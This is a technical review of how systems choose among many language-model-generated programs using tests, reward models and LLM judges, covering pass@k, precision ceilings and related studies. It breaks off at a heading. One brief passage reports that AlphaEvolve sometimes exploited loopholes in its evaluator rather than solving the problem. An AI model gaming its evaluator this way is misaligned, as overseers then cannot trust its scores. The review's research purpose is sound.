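# Scoring candidate programs with reward models and LLM judges in program synthesis search

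## Generating many programs and choosing one

Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program from a description of what it should do. Older methods start from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. In newer methods, a large language model writes the code from a request in ordinary language, without a proof that it is correct. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of both, credits much of the spread of the newer methods to Codex, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. Codex took the opening line of a function and a short English comment on its purpose, and wrote the rest.

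A model can generate a hundred programs for the same request, and often a few of them work where the first did not. The user wants only one, so the system needs a way to choose. A candidate is a program, or a patch to an existing codebase, that a model has generated and that nobody yet knows to be correct. A scorer, which many papers call a "verifier", gives candidates a score or a verdict. It can be a set of tests, a reward model or an LLM judge. A reward model has learned from labelled examples to output a number for how good or how likely correct a candidate is. An LLM judge is a language model prompted for a verdict, a grade or a preference.

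### Why one request gives different programs

A language model writes code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number $z$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, give the usual formula, in which $T$ is a setting called temperature:

$$P_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

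As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token, and the same request gives the same program every time. Above zero, the model samples at random from the distribution. Two runs may differ by a renamed variable or by the whole algorithm, as Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Pass@k*.

Suppose the model is asked to "return the second-largest distinct number in a list" and has written `sorted(`. Only two tokens are plausible next, `set` and `xs` (the name of the list), and $z$ is one unit higher for `set`. The model writes `set` 99.3% of the time at temperature 0.2 and 78% of the time at 0.8. Choosing `set` leads to the correct program, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which removes duplicates, sorts, and takes the second number from the end. Choosing `xs` leads to `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which is wrong because it returns 5 for the list [5, 5, 3] when the answer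 is 3.

With many tries, variety is worth more than a safe first guess, so a higher temperature can work better than a low one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that presented Codex, found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 with a single try and 0.8 with a hundred. In experiments with *S** (2025), a system for sampling and selecting code, the chance that at least one sample was correct rose up to a temperature of about 0.7 and then levelled off or fell.

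A large pool also contains less variety than its size suggests. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models write 50 programs for each of 1,000 contest problems and estimated the effective number of different algorithms in each pool. The most varied model's figure was 4.84, compared with 14.27 for human solutions, even though the human pools were about half the size. This matters for any method that treats agreement among candidates as evidence, because the candidates are far from independent.

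### Five candidates

Say that five draws for the second-largest request produce the programs below, and that every list contains at least two different numbers.

| Candidate | What the program does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | Yes |
| B | Finds the largest number, then the largest of those not equal to it | Yes |
| C | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | No: fails when the largest number is repeated |
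| D | Scans once, keeping a largest and a second-largest that both start at 0 | No: fails when the answer is negative |
| E | `sorted(set(xs))[1]` | No: returns the second-smallest |

The pool contains a right answer, so the task counts towards coverage: the share of tasks for which at least one of $k$ candidates is correct. Papers write this as pass@k. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating $n$ candidates for a task, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing the chance that a random draw of $k$ contains at least one of them:

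$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then average over tasks. Here $n$ is 5 and $c$ is 2, so pass@1 is 0.4, pass@2 is 0.7 and pass@4 is 1, since any four of the five programs must include A or B.

Drawing more samples can raise coverage substantially on hard tasks. One problem in the Codex paper had a 0.5% chance of success per sample, so a hundred independent samples give a 39% chance of at least one success. This calculation requires each sample to be a separate attempt at the whole task. Jiang and colleagues describe benchmark code that instead counted the unit tests run on a single attempt as samples. As a result, a program that failed the task by passing only 4 of 10 tests received a "pass@5" of 0.976.

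Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle that already knows the tests chooses among k samples. No selection method can beat it, and real ones do worse. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of 100 samples was correct for 77.5% of problems, while choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model that generated it solved 44.5%.

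### What each scorer has to go on

Suppose the request comes with two example tests, one where [3, 1, 2] should give 2 and another where [4, 9, 7, 1] should give 7. Execution-based scoring runs the candidates on these tests. A, B, C and D pass both. E passes the first, because the second-smallest of three different numbers is also the second-largest, but fails the other. Neither list contains a repeated or negative number, so the four survivors are tied. A random pick among them is right half the time, compared with two times in five without any tests.

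A reward model is usually execution-free, meaning it scores a program from the request and the program text without running anything. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the common construction, a language model with an extra layer on top that developers train to output a single score. Such a model could rank either A or C higher even though both pass the tests, because their texts differ by one call to `set` and C looks just as tidy. The score comes without reasons, so the user can't tell which difference affected it.

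The LLM judge works from the same text but usually writes out an analysis before its verdict. It may notice the word "distinct", work through [5, 5, 3] by hand, and reject C. Two tests with no repeated values can't expose C's error. The judge may also reject B because it crashes on [4, 4]. That argument can sound convincing, but it is irrelevant because the list has no second-largest distinct number and A crashes on it too.

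### Accepting one candidate and ranking several

Scorers do two different jobs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, separate verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, from ranking, which selects the best of several. If the rule is "accept a candidate that passes both example tests", the five verdicts fall out like this:

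| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate is correct | Right: A, B | False rejection: none |
| Candidate is wrong | False acceptance: C, D | Right: E |

A false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection. After a false rejection, the system can generate more candidates to find another good one, but a false acceptance ends the search and leaves the user with a broken program. Stroebl and colleagues stress that further sampling does not make an accepted program more likely to be correct.

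Researchers can vary how strict the filter is. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares a scorer that accepts every program, artificial scorers built to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs, and real test suites. Programs count as correct if they pass the strictest suite, which is also one of the scorers being compared. Most benchmarks instead determine correctness with hidden tests that the selection method cannot use.

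Ranking needs other measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means every correct candidate scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Here are two reward models with made-up scores.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | E (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
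| Second reward model | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

There are six ways to pair a correct candidate with a wrong one. Each model scores the correct candidate higher in four of them, so both have an AUC of 0.67. If we return only the top-scoring candidate, the first model gives us C, which is broken, and the second gives us A, which is correct. If we instead accept every candidate that scores above 0.5, the first model accepts A, B and C, two of which are correct, while the second accepts A, C and D, only one of which is correct. The second model is therefore better for choosing one program and the first is better for filtering, but their AUCs don't show this difference.

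Calibration is how closely scores match real frequencies. If scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the candidates scored 0.9 are correct. Halving every score in the table leaves the rankings and AUC unchanged, but it changes the probability each score implies, and a cutoff of 0.5 then rejects all five candidates. A system that always returns the top candidate can work with poorly calibrated scores, but a system needs good calibration if it has to decide whether that candidate is good enough or whether to sample again.

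### One at a time, in pairs, or as a list

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of language models as judges of software, defines three formats for judging. Point-wise judging evaluates one candidate at a time and usually returns a grade or a category. It needs only one call per candidate, but coarse grades produce ties. On a scale of one to five, A, B and C might all get a five.

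In pairwise judging, the judge sees two candidates together and picks the better one. This suits A and C, because the comparison draws attention to the one thing that differs. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five candidates to 4,950 for a hundred. A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best program. Verdicts can also be inconsistent, as when a judge prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A. The verdict may also depend on which program comes first in the prompt. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) notes that reward models that score each candidate separately do not have this problem.

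In list-wise judging, the model receives the whole pool of candidate programs in one prompt and either ranks them or picks only the best. A large pool of long candidates, such as a hundred patches to a large codebase, may not fit in the prompt.

### What a search does with the score

Best-of-N, the simplest way to use a score, generates N candidates, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. *CodeChemist* (2025) lists trained reward models, LLM judges and majority votes as the usual selectors, and says they often struggle to find the best candidate. Because scoring happens only after the candidates are generated, inaccurate scores can lead to a poor choice from a good pool, but they cannot affect what the model writes.

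Tree search uses the score along the way. In the version that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *AdverMCTS*, each node is a partial line of reasoning about the problem. The search walks down from the root, at each step taking the branch with the largest value of

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1 + N_{\text{branch}}}$$

where $Q$ is the branch's estimated value from earlier scores, $P$ is the probability the language model gave it, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets the appetite for exploration. A branch that has scored well attracts more visits; so does one that the search has hardly tried. At the end of the path the model proposes several next thoughts and writes a full program from a new one. The system scores the program, largely by the share of visible tests it passes, and uses the result to update every node on the path. Then it starts again from the root.

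Other tree searches repair finished programs, and they too are usually guided by the share of tests passed. This is a crude measure of how close a program is to being correct. For example, E passes only half the example tests but needs just one number changed, from `[1]` to `[-2]`. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to also use the text of the failure and of each proposed edit, and to rank the edits before the repair model carries them out. On problems outside the small model's training data, the search needed 11.5 program revisions on average to reach a fix, compared with 14.6 for the best competing method. This scorer helps a search that already has real tests, and searching without them is harder. In *ReMCTS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tree search guided by visible tests beat direct generation in 8 of 10 combinations of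 model and benchmark, while search guided only by a substitute score was less stable.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better programs, an evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the high scorers become the parents of the next round. In one example, a program builds a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-sided loops. The score is the number of edges, minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. This score can rise in small steps, which guide the search toward better programs. The second-largest task gives the search little guidance, because a program's score can only change by whole tests passed.

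Here the score determines what the model writes next, so a flaw in the score carries over from one generation to the next. Georgiev and colleagues report that the system sometimes found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper on running such searches, adds a second agent solely to reject programs that exploit the evaluator.

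### Why tests do not settle the matter

Running a program shows what it outputs, but not whether that output is correct, and the correct output is often unknown when a candidate has to be chosen. He, Wang and colleagues observe that tests rarely exist before the function does. Their system, DiffCodeGen, gets around this by running every candidate on automatically generated inputs and choosing from the largest group that behaves alike. This works on [5, 5, 3], where A, B and D return 3 while C and E return 5, because the majority happens to be right.

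Where tests exist, there are usually few of them. HumanEval, the set of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has on average 7.7 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests and found that nearly all models' scores dropped, with pass@100 falling by as much as 28.9%. Wrong programs had therefore been passing even a benchmark's official tests, and more will pass the two or three examples in a typical request.

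The model can write the missing tests itself. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) has the model write several tests for each candidate, pools the tests, runs every candidate on all of them, and returns the one that passes the most. According to the paper, the tests must be sound, meaning that their expected outputs are correct, and they must separate good candidates from bad. Adding [5, 5, 3] → 3 to the two example tests eliminates C but leaves D tied with A and B. However, a model that overlooks "distinct" when writing code may also overlook it when writing tests, and produce [5, 5, 3] → 5. C then passes all three tests and every other candidate passes two, so the method returns the wrong program.

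Part of the system built by Li and colleagues searches for inputs on which the surviving candidates disagree, and an LLM then decides which output is right. The resulting tests caught 165 of the 291 programs that had passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones. They also wrongly rejected 16.1% of the correct programs. On TACO, a collection of contest problems, 80% of the tests were valid when the LLM chose the expected output, compared with 38% when it came from a majority vote among the candidates.

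## Repeated-sampling experiments: correct programs appear but are not picked

Much of the recent work on choosing among samples builds on experiments in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The experiments gave language models problems from five benchmarks and sampled up to 10,000 independent attempts at each.

| Benchmark | Task | Problems | Attempts at each | What checks an attempt |
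|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 128 | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MATH | Harder mathematics problems | 128 | 10,000 | Answer key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | Formal proofs in the language Lean | 130 | 10,000 | Proof checker |
| CodeContests | Programming-contest problems | 140 | 10,000 | Hidden tests |
| SWE-bench Lite | Real GitHub issues, each in its own codebase | 300 | 250 | The codebase's unit tests |

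The main runs used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. The issues in SWE-bench Lite involve more text than those models can take in, so the team used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct there, along with software that lets a model search and edit a codebase. Each attempt at an issue is a full session of searching and editing that ends in a patch.

Brown and colleagues estimated coverage with Chen and colleagues' pass@k formula. Coverage $c$ rose on all five benchmarks and often came close to the curve

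$$c \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data and are both negative, so that coverage approaches 100% as $k$ grows. The small model Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% of the contest problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. More attempts only help a model that has some chance of success, however. None of the models in the older Pythia family solved a single contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

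On SWE-bench Lite, the share of issues solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%, but it submitted only one patch per issue. The 56% figure measures coverage, meaning that an issue counted as solved if any of its 250 patches passed the hidden tests used to decide correctness. The paper's price comparison also uses coverage. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, and one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, but the five-attempt figure assumes that a correct patch is always picked if there is one, at no added cost. CodeMonkeys, a 2025 system, had to choose its patches without the hidden tests.

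### Choosing without the answer key

Brown and colleagues tested realistic selection only on mathematics. Using samples from the smaller Llama model, they tried three methods: returning the most common final answer, returning the answer that a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. On MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, while the accuracy of the best method rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, 126 of the 128 problems had a correct answer among the samples, and the best method returned a correct answer for 53.

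Majority voting stops improving because drawing more samples does not change which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 3% of the time and a particular wrong answer 20% of the time. A hundred samples contain about 3 right answers and 20 copies of the wrong one, and ten thousand contain about 300 and 2,000. The extra samples make it almost certain both that the pool contains a right answer and that the wrong one wins the vote. Much of the growth in coverage comes from problems like this, because the problems a model solves often are already covered after a few samples.

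A reward model can in principle pick out a rare correct answer, but performance with ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model that ranked well for reasoning at the time, also levelled off at around 100 samples. Brown and colleagues graded 105 correct GSM8K solutions by hand to check whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses with unsound reasoning, which would leave a scorer nothing to recognise. The reasoning was sound in more than 90% of the solutions. On problems that the generating model got right at most a tenth of the time, it was sound in 11 of 15, and three of the other four came from a single problem whose answer key was wrong.

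The gap also exists for code, for example in decompilation, where a model turns a compiled program back into readable source code. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation*, Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues (2026) drew 100 candidates per function and compared 18 ways of choosing one. They used two benchmarks and gave the model either raw assembly or the rough reconstruction from Ghidra, a standard decompiler.

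| Benchmark and input | Random choice | Best method that runs nothing | Choice by running the code | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Decompile, Ghidra | 68.2% | 73.3% | 70.8% | 92.7% |
| HumanEval-Decompile, assembly | 47.0% | 55.0% | 51.8% | 80.4% |
| ExeBench, Ghidra | 69.5% | 72.5% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| ExeBench, assembly | 59.4% | 65.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% |

In three of the four rows, the best method that doesn't run the code is to return the candidate the decompiling model rated most probable. In the third row, it is to return the candidate most similar to the rest of the pool. These methods gain between 3 and 8 percentage points over a random choice, while a perfect choice would gain between 16 and 33. Running the code does almost as well as a perfect choice on ExeBench, but worse than the model's own probabilities on HumanEval-Decompile. Mächtle and colleagues conclude that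 execution is most useful with precise input-output pairs, which people who reverse-engineer real software rarely have. The percentages leave out every function for which no candidate compiled. This excludes 572 of 1,000 functions in the last row, so coverage of the full sample would be far lower.

### When the tests are wrong

Brown and colleagues also checked the tests behind their coverage figures. On SWE-bench Lite, 34 of the 300 issues (11.3%) had flaky tests, which can give different results on the same patch. For 30 of these issues, even the benchmark's reference fix sometimes failed. In other cases, the flakiness depends on the patch. Two issues involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference fixes sort the items and always pass, but a patch that doesn't sort them passes only when they happen to come out in the expected order.

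Flaky tests cause more errors as the number of candidates grows. If a wrong patch has a one-in-ten chance of passing, a single wrong patch will usually fail, but about 25 out of 250 will pass, and the issue will count as solved. For the 34 affected issues, Brown and colleagues ran the tests 11 times on each patch and used the majority result. If the runs are independent, this reduces the chance of any of the 250 wrong patches passing to about 7% in this example. The rise in coverage looked much the same when they excluded the 34 issues.

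CodeContests has the opposite problem, in that its tests reject some correct programs. Of the 122 test problems that come with Python solutions known to be correct, 35 have at least one such solution that fails the tests. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one of them. Many tests were also made by automatically changing older ones, and some of the resulting inputs break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. On these problems a correct program passes only if it also happens to produce the expected output, so some of the gain from extra samples comes from matching that output by chance.

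Adding more tests does not remove such faults. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to two existing sets of short Python problems. They dropped 57 of the 378 problems in MBPP+. In 28 of these, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it, mostly because of a bug in how the benchmark compared large numbers. In the other 29, some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. They dropped 14 HumanEval+ problems for the same reason.

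### Why a weak model may never catch up

Stroebl and colleagues studied how much of the gain from repeated sampling remains when the tests used to choose a program are weaker than the tests used to decide whether it is correct. They selected programs using HumanEval's original tests and counted a selected program as correct only if it also passed the extended tests in HumanEval+. They did the same with MBPP. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

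The wrong programs that passed the original tests often had ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded each number down to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Another was supposed to sort number words such as "three one three" but dropped the repeats. Some verdicts are more debatable. One program raised an error on an empty list, where the extended tests require it to return an empty list, and Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are often unclear about such cases.

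Now suppose that a weak model writes 100 programs for a problem, that 30 of them pass the original tests, and that 21 of those 30 are correct. A system that samples until a program passes will return a correct one 70% of the time, and a larger budget does not raise that figure. This share of accepted candidates that are correct is called the precision ceiling. If a strong model gets the problem right 80% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model cannot match it on any budget. The general condition is

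$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{correct}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{passes the tests})$$

Stroebl and colleagues found that many weaker models were in this position relative to a single attempt by GPT-4o. The less accurate a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. However, a weak model's errors can be easier to catch. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs are still more reliable because it writes far fewer wrong ones.

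The argument applies only to a system that returns the first passing program or a random passing program. A second scorer that ranked the accepted programs could do better. The effect also comes mainly from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 remaining HumanEval problems, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on those problems.

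### How many attempts are worth making

So far a wrong program has counted the same as no program. In practice it may be worse, since someone has to find the bug or live with it. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a value of 1 to a correct program, a penalty to an accepted wrong program, and zero when nothing passed.

Their simplified model shows the effect of more attempts, using figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Llama gets the easy problems, 58% of the total, right 87% of the time, and the hard ones, the other 42%, right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and reject three-quarters of the wrong ones. The simplified model gives the following results for 1,000 problems when sampling on each problem stops once a program passes.

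| Attempt | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Problems still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 559 | 110 | 331 |
| Second | 85 | 61 | 184 |
| Third | 28 | 39 | 117 |

By the third attempt only the hard problems remain, and on these a program that passes the tests is more often wrong than right, even though neither the model nor the tests have got worse. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit of a correct one, a second attempt is still worthwhile but a third is not. If the harm is twice the benefit, the system should stop after one attempt. If it is ten times the benefit, the system should not use this model at all.

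The actual samples gave similar results. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even with no penalty for sampling itself. At lower penalties, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, whose share of wrong programs rose only slowly with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed.

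In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, people wrote the tests. If a model has to write them, a weak model may write worse tests than a strong one. The researchers suspected that this would widen the gap between models but left the question open.

### Tests that the model writes itself

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, first compared small and large versions of the same coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder. They used each benchmark's visible tests to select a program and separate tests to judge whether it was correct. Eight attempts by the version with 7 billion parameters matched one attempt by the 32-billion version on MBPP+ (77.8% against 77.9%) and beat it on HumanEval+ (89.4% against 85.1%). This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, since a weaker model can still catch up unless the gap between the models is too large. The 3-billion version, also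 with eight attempts, stayed behind on MBPP+ at 74.2%. Galanti and colleagues also used the model's own probabilities to rank the programs that passed the visible tests, whereas Stroebl and colleagues took the first program that passed.

A compressed copy of the 7-billion-parameter model then wrote tests. The selection rule, CodeT, groups programs that pass the same tests. The comparison below also includes LiveCodeBench, which has recent contest problems, and BigCodeBench, which has more practical programming tasks.

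| Benchmark | 7B, one attempt | 7B, 50 attempts, its own tests | 7B, 50 attempts, visible tests | 32B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 56.6% |

The small model overtakes the large one on all four benchmarks with the visible tests, and on two with tests it wrote itself. Self-written tests are therefore much better than no tests but clearly worse than externally provided ones, especially on BigCodeBench.

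Galanti and colleagues raised the number of candidates to 500 to find out where the rest is lost, and separated three kinds of failure. In the first, the pool contains no correct program, as happened on 57% of the LiveCodeBench problems. In the second, a correct and a wrong program pass and fail exactly the same tests, as A and C do on the two example tests for the second-largest number, so no rule based on those tests can tell them apart. This accounted for a loss of 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In the third, the test results do separate the programs, but CodeT picks the wrong group, which accounted for a loss of 4.3 to 7.7 points. Better tests would thus have helped more than a better selection rule on the benchmarks where the tests were least informative.

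### The gap with a reasoning model

The models in the 2024 experiments were weak by current standards, and selection can add less when the model is better. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues. One attempt solved 67.0% of the issues. Coverage was 79.0% with eight attempts and only 79.2% with sixteen. The room for improvement was 12 points, compared with 40 in Brown and colleagues' experiment, which used a different benchmark and many more attempts.

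This time the hidden tests played no part in the choice. A language model first accepted or rejected each patch on its own and then compared the surviving patches in pairs. The patches it chose solved 76.4% of the issues. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measure selection by the share of the possible gain that it achieves:

$$\frac{76.4 - 67.0}{79.0 - 67.0} = 78.3\%$$

Of the issues the system still failed, 89% had no correct patch among the eight, so perfect selection would have added only 2.6 points.

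The result depends heavily on the selector. In a second pool of patches, from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, coverage was almost the same, at 79.2%, but selection achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Shown one correct and one wrong patch, the judge preferred the correct one about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues also gave the judge access to the codebase, that figure rose to 59%. With the same patches to choose from, the share of the possible gain rose to 40%, and the share of issues solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%.

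## How a scorer's errors cap success: the SPLIT study

Sunkaraneni and colleagues' two pools of patches had almost the same coverage, but selection worked far better on one than on the other. Iyengar derives a formula for how often selection succeeds, given how often the generating model is right and how often the scorer makes each kind of error. The formula is the core of SPLIT, a method for dividing a fixed budget between generating candidates and checking them. Iyengar tested it on data released by other teams, including samples from Brown and colleagues and from Stroebl and colleagues.

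### From error rates to a success rate

For a single task, the solve rate $p$ is the chance that a candidate is correct. The scorer accepts a correct candidate with probability $t$ (true acceptance) and a wrong one with probability $f$ (false acceptance). The system draws $N$ candidates, discards those the scorer rejects, and returns one of the rest at random. If the scorer rejects them all, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

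A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $a = tp$. It is wrong but accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. The chance that the scorer accepts a candidate at all is therefore

$$s = a + f(1-p)$$

The scorer rejects all $N$ candidates with probability $(1-s)^N$, so the system has something to return with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Whatever it returns is correct with probability $a/s$, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the success rate:

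$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

As $N$ grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and success levels off at $a/s$, the precision ceiling.

Suppose $t$ is 0.9, $f$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.2. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 are correct, and the scorer accepts 180 of them. It also accepts 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so the ceiling on success is 180/260, or 69%. With ten candidates, there is a 95% chance that the scorer accepts at least one, so success is 95% of 69%, or 66%, while coverage is 89%. The table also shows a harder task, where only one candidate in a hundred is correct.

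| Candidates | Success, $p$ = 0.2 | Coverage, $p$ = 0.2 | Success, $p$ = 0.01 | Coverage, $p$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 66% | 89% | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 69% | almost 100% | 8.3% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 69% | almost 100% | 8.3% | almost 100% |

With few candidates, success stays close to coverage. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most $Nf$, where $N$ is the number of candidates and $f$ is the false-acceptance rate. If $f$ is 0.001, the reduction is at most one percentage point with ten candidates, but it could be far larger with a thousand. A scorer can therefore look almost perfect in a small trial even if its errors would limit success in a large search.

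In Iyengar's simulations on contest problems, stopping at the first acceptance achieved about the same success rate for 5 to 25% less money. Spending the savings on the problems still open raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The formula assumes independent candidates, so it does not apply to evolutionary searches, where earlier scores influence later programs.

### Rare correct programs

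The effect of the solve rate is easier to see in odds. Before scoring, the odds that a candidate is correct are $p$ to $1-p$. Acceptance multiplies them by $t/f$:

$$\frac{\text{accepted and correct}}{\text{accepted and wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

In the example, $t/f$ is 9. At a solve rate of 0.2, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, which is 69%. At 0.01, odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11, which is 8.3%. Raising the ceiling on the harder task to 90% requires odds of 9 to 1, so $f$ would have to be about 0.001, which means rejecting about 999 of every 1,000 wrong programs. Accepting every correct program ($t = 1$) without lowering $f$ would raise the ceiling only from 8.3% to 9.2%.

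This limit is serious because tasks with rare correct programs are the ones that need a large search. Real scorers are often far too lenient for these tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of scorer errors, cites an LLM judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. At those error rates, the ceiling is 38% at a solve rate of 0.2 and 2.5% at 0.01. The review also cites a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its ceilings would be 88% and 23% at the same solve rates. The reward model would do worse than the judge with one candidate and much better with many. This comparison may overstate the reward model's advantage, because the wrong answers it was tested on were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes.

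As in Stroebl and colleagues' simplified model, a long run of rejections suggests a low solve rate. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If it accepts one answer in 10, about 9% of the accepted answers are wrong, but if it accepts one in 50, about half are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this pattern for mathematics problems. Human experts then re-checked accepted solutions and found that more were wrong on problems where the model had needed more attempts.

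The ceiling also has to be calculated separately for each task. If half the tasks have a solve rate of 0.2 and half have 0.01, the average ceiling is 39%, but applying the formula to the average solve rate gives 51%. Real benchmarks can be just as uneven. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar puts the true figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

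### Where to set the threshold

If a scorer outputs a number, raising the acceptance threshold lowers both $t$ and $f$. With a single candidate, the formula reduces to $S_1 = tp$, so a higher threshold can only reduce success. It may reject a correct candidate, and rejecting a wrong one doesn't help because there is no other to return.

Iyengar measured the loss on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using recorded attempts by a coding agent. A scorer from the R2E-Gym project estimated the probability that each patch was correct, without running the code. With one attempt per issue and no scorer, the agent solved 32.5%. When the system returned only patches that scored at least 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the scorer rejected about 23% of the correct patches. SPLIT set no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

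These figures treat a missing patch as no better than a wrong one, but a developer who has to review every patch may prefer no patch to a wrong one. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, tested thresholds on 174 bugs that people had reported at Google, with 20 repair attempts per bug. For each patch, a language model first used the bug report and the original code to describe what a good fix should do. A second call then judged the patch against that description. All the patches had already compiled and broken no existing tests before this step.

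| Patches shown to the developer | Wrong patches accepted | Shown patches that fix the bug (average per bug) | Fall in bugs fixed with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 14% | none |
| Those the judge approves | 28% | 16% | 2 points |
| Top quarter by judge's score | 13% | 21% | 4 points |
| Top tenth by judge's score | 4% | 29% | 7 points |

Without the written description, the judge approved 64% of wrong patches instead of 28%. Even at the strictest setting, most of the patches shown were wrong, because the agent rarely fixed these bugs.

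The odds formula suggests a second remedy, attempting only tasks with a higher solve rate. Cambronero and colleagues had a language model read each bug report before the repair began and predict whether the agent would succeed. Keeping only the 39 most promising bugs raised the success rate of a single attempt from 11% to 21%. Adding the strictest patch threshold raised it to 53%, but left patches for only 12 of the 174 bugs.

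### Returning the highest score

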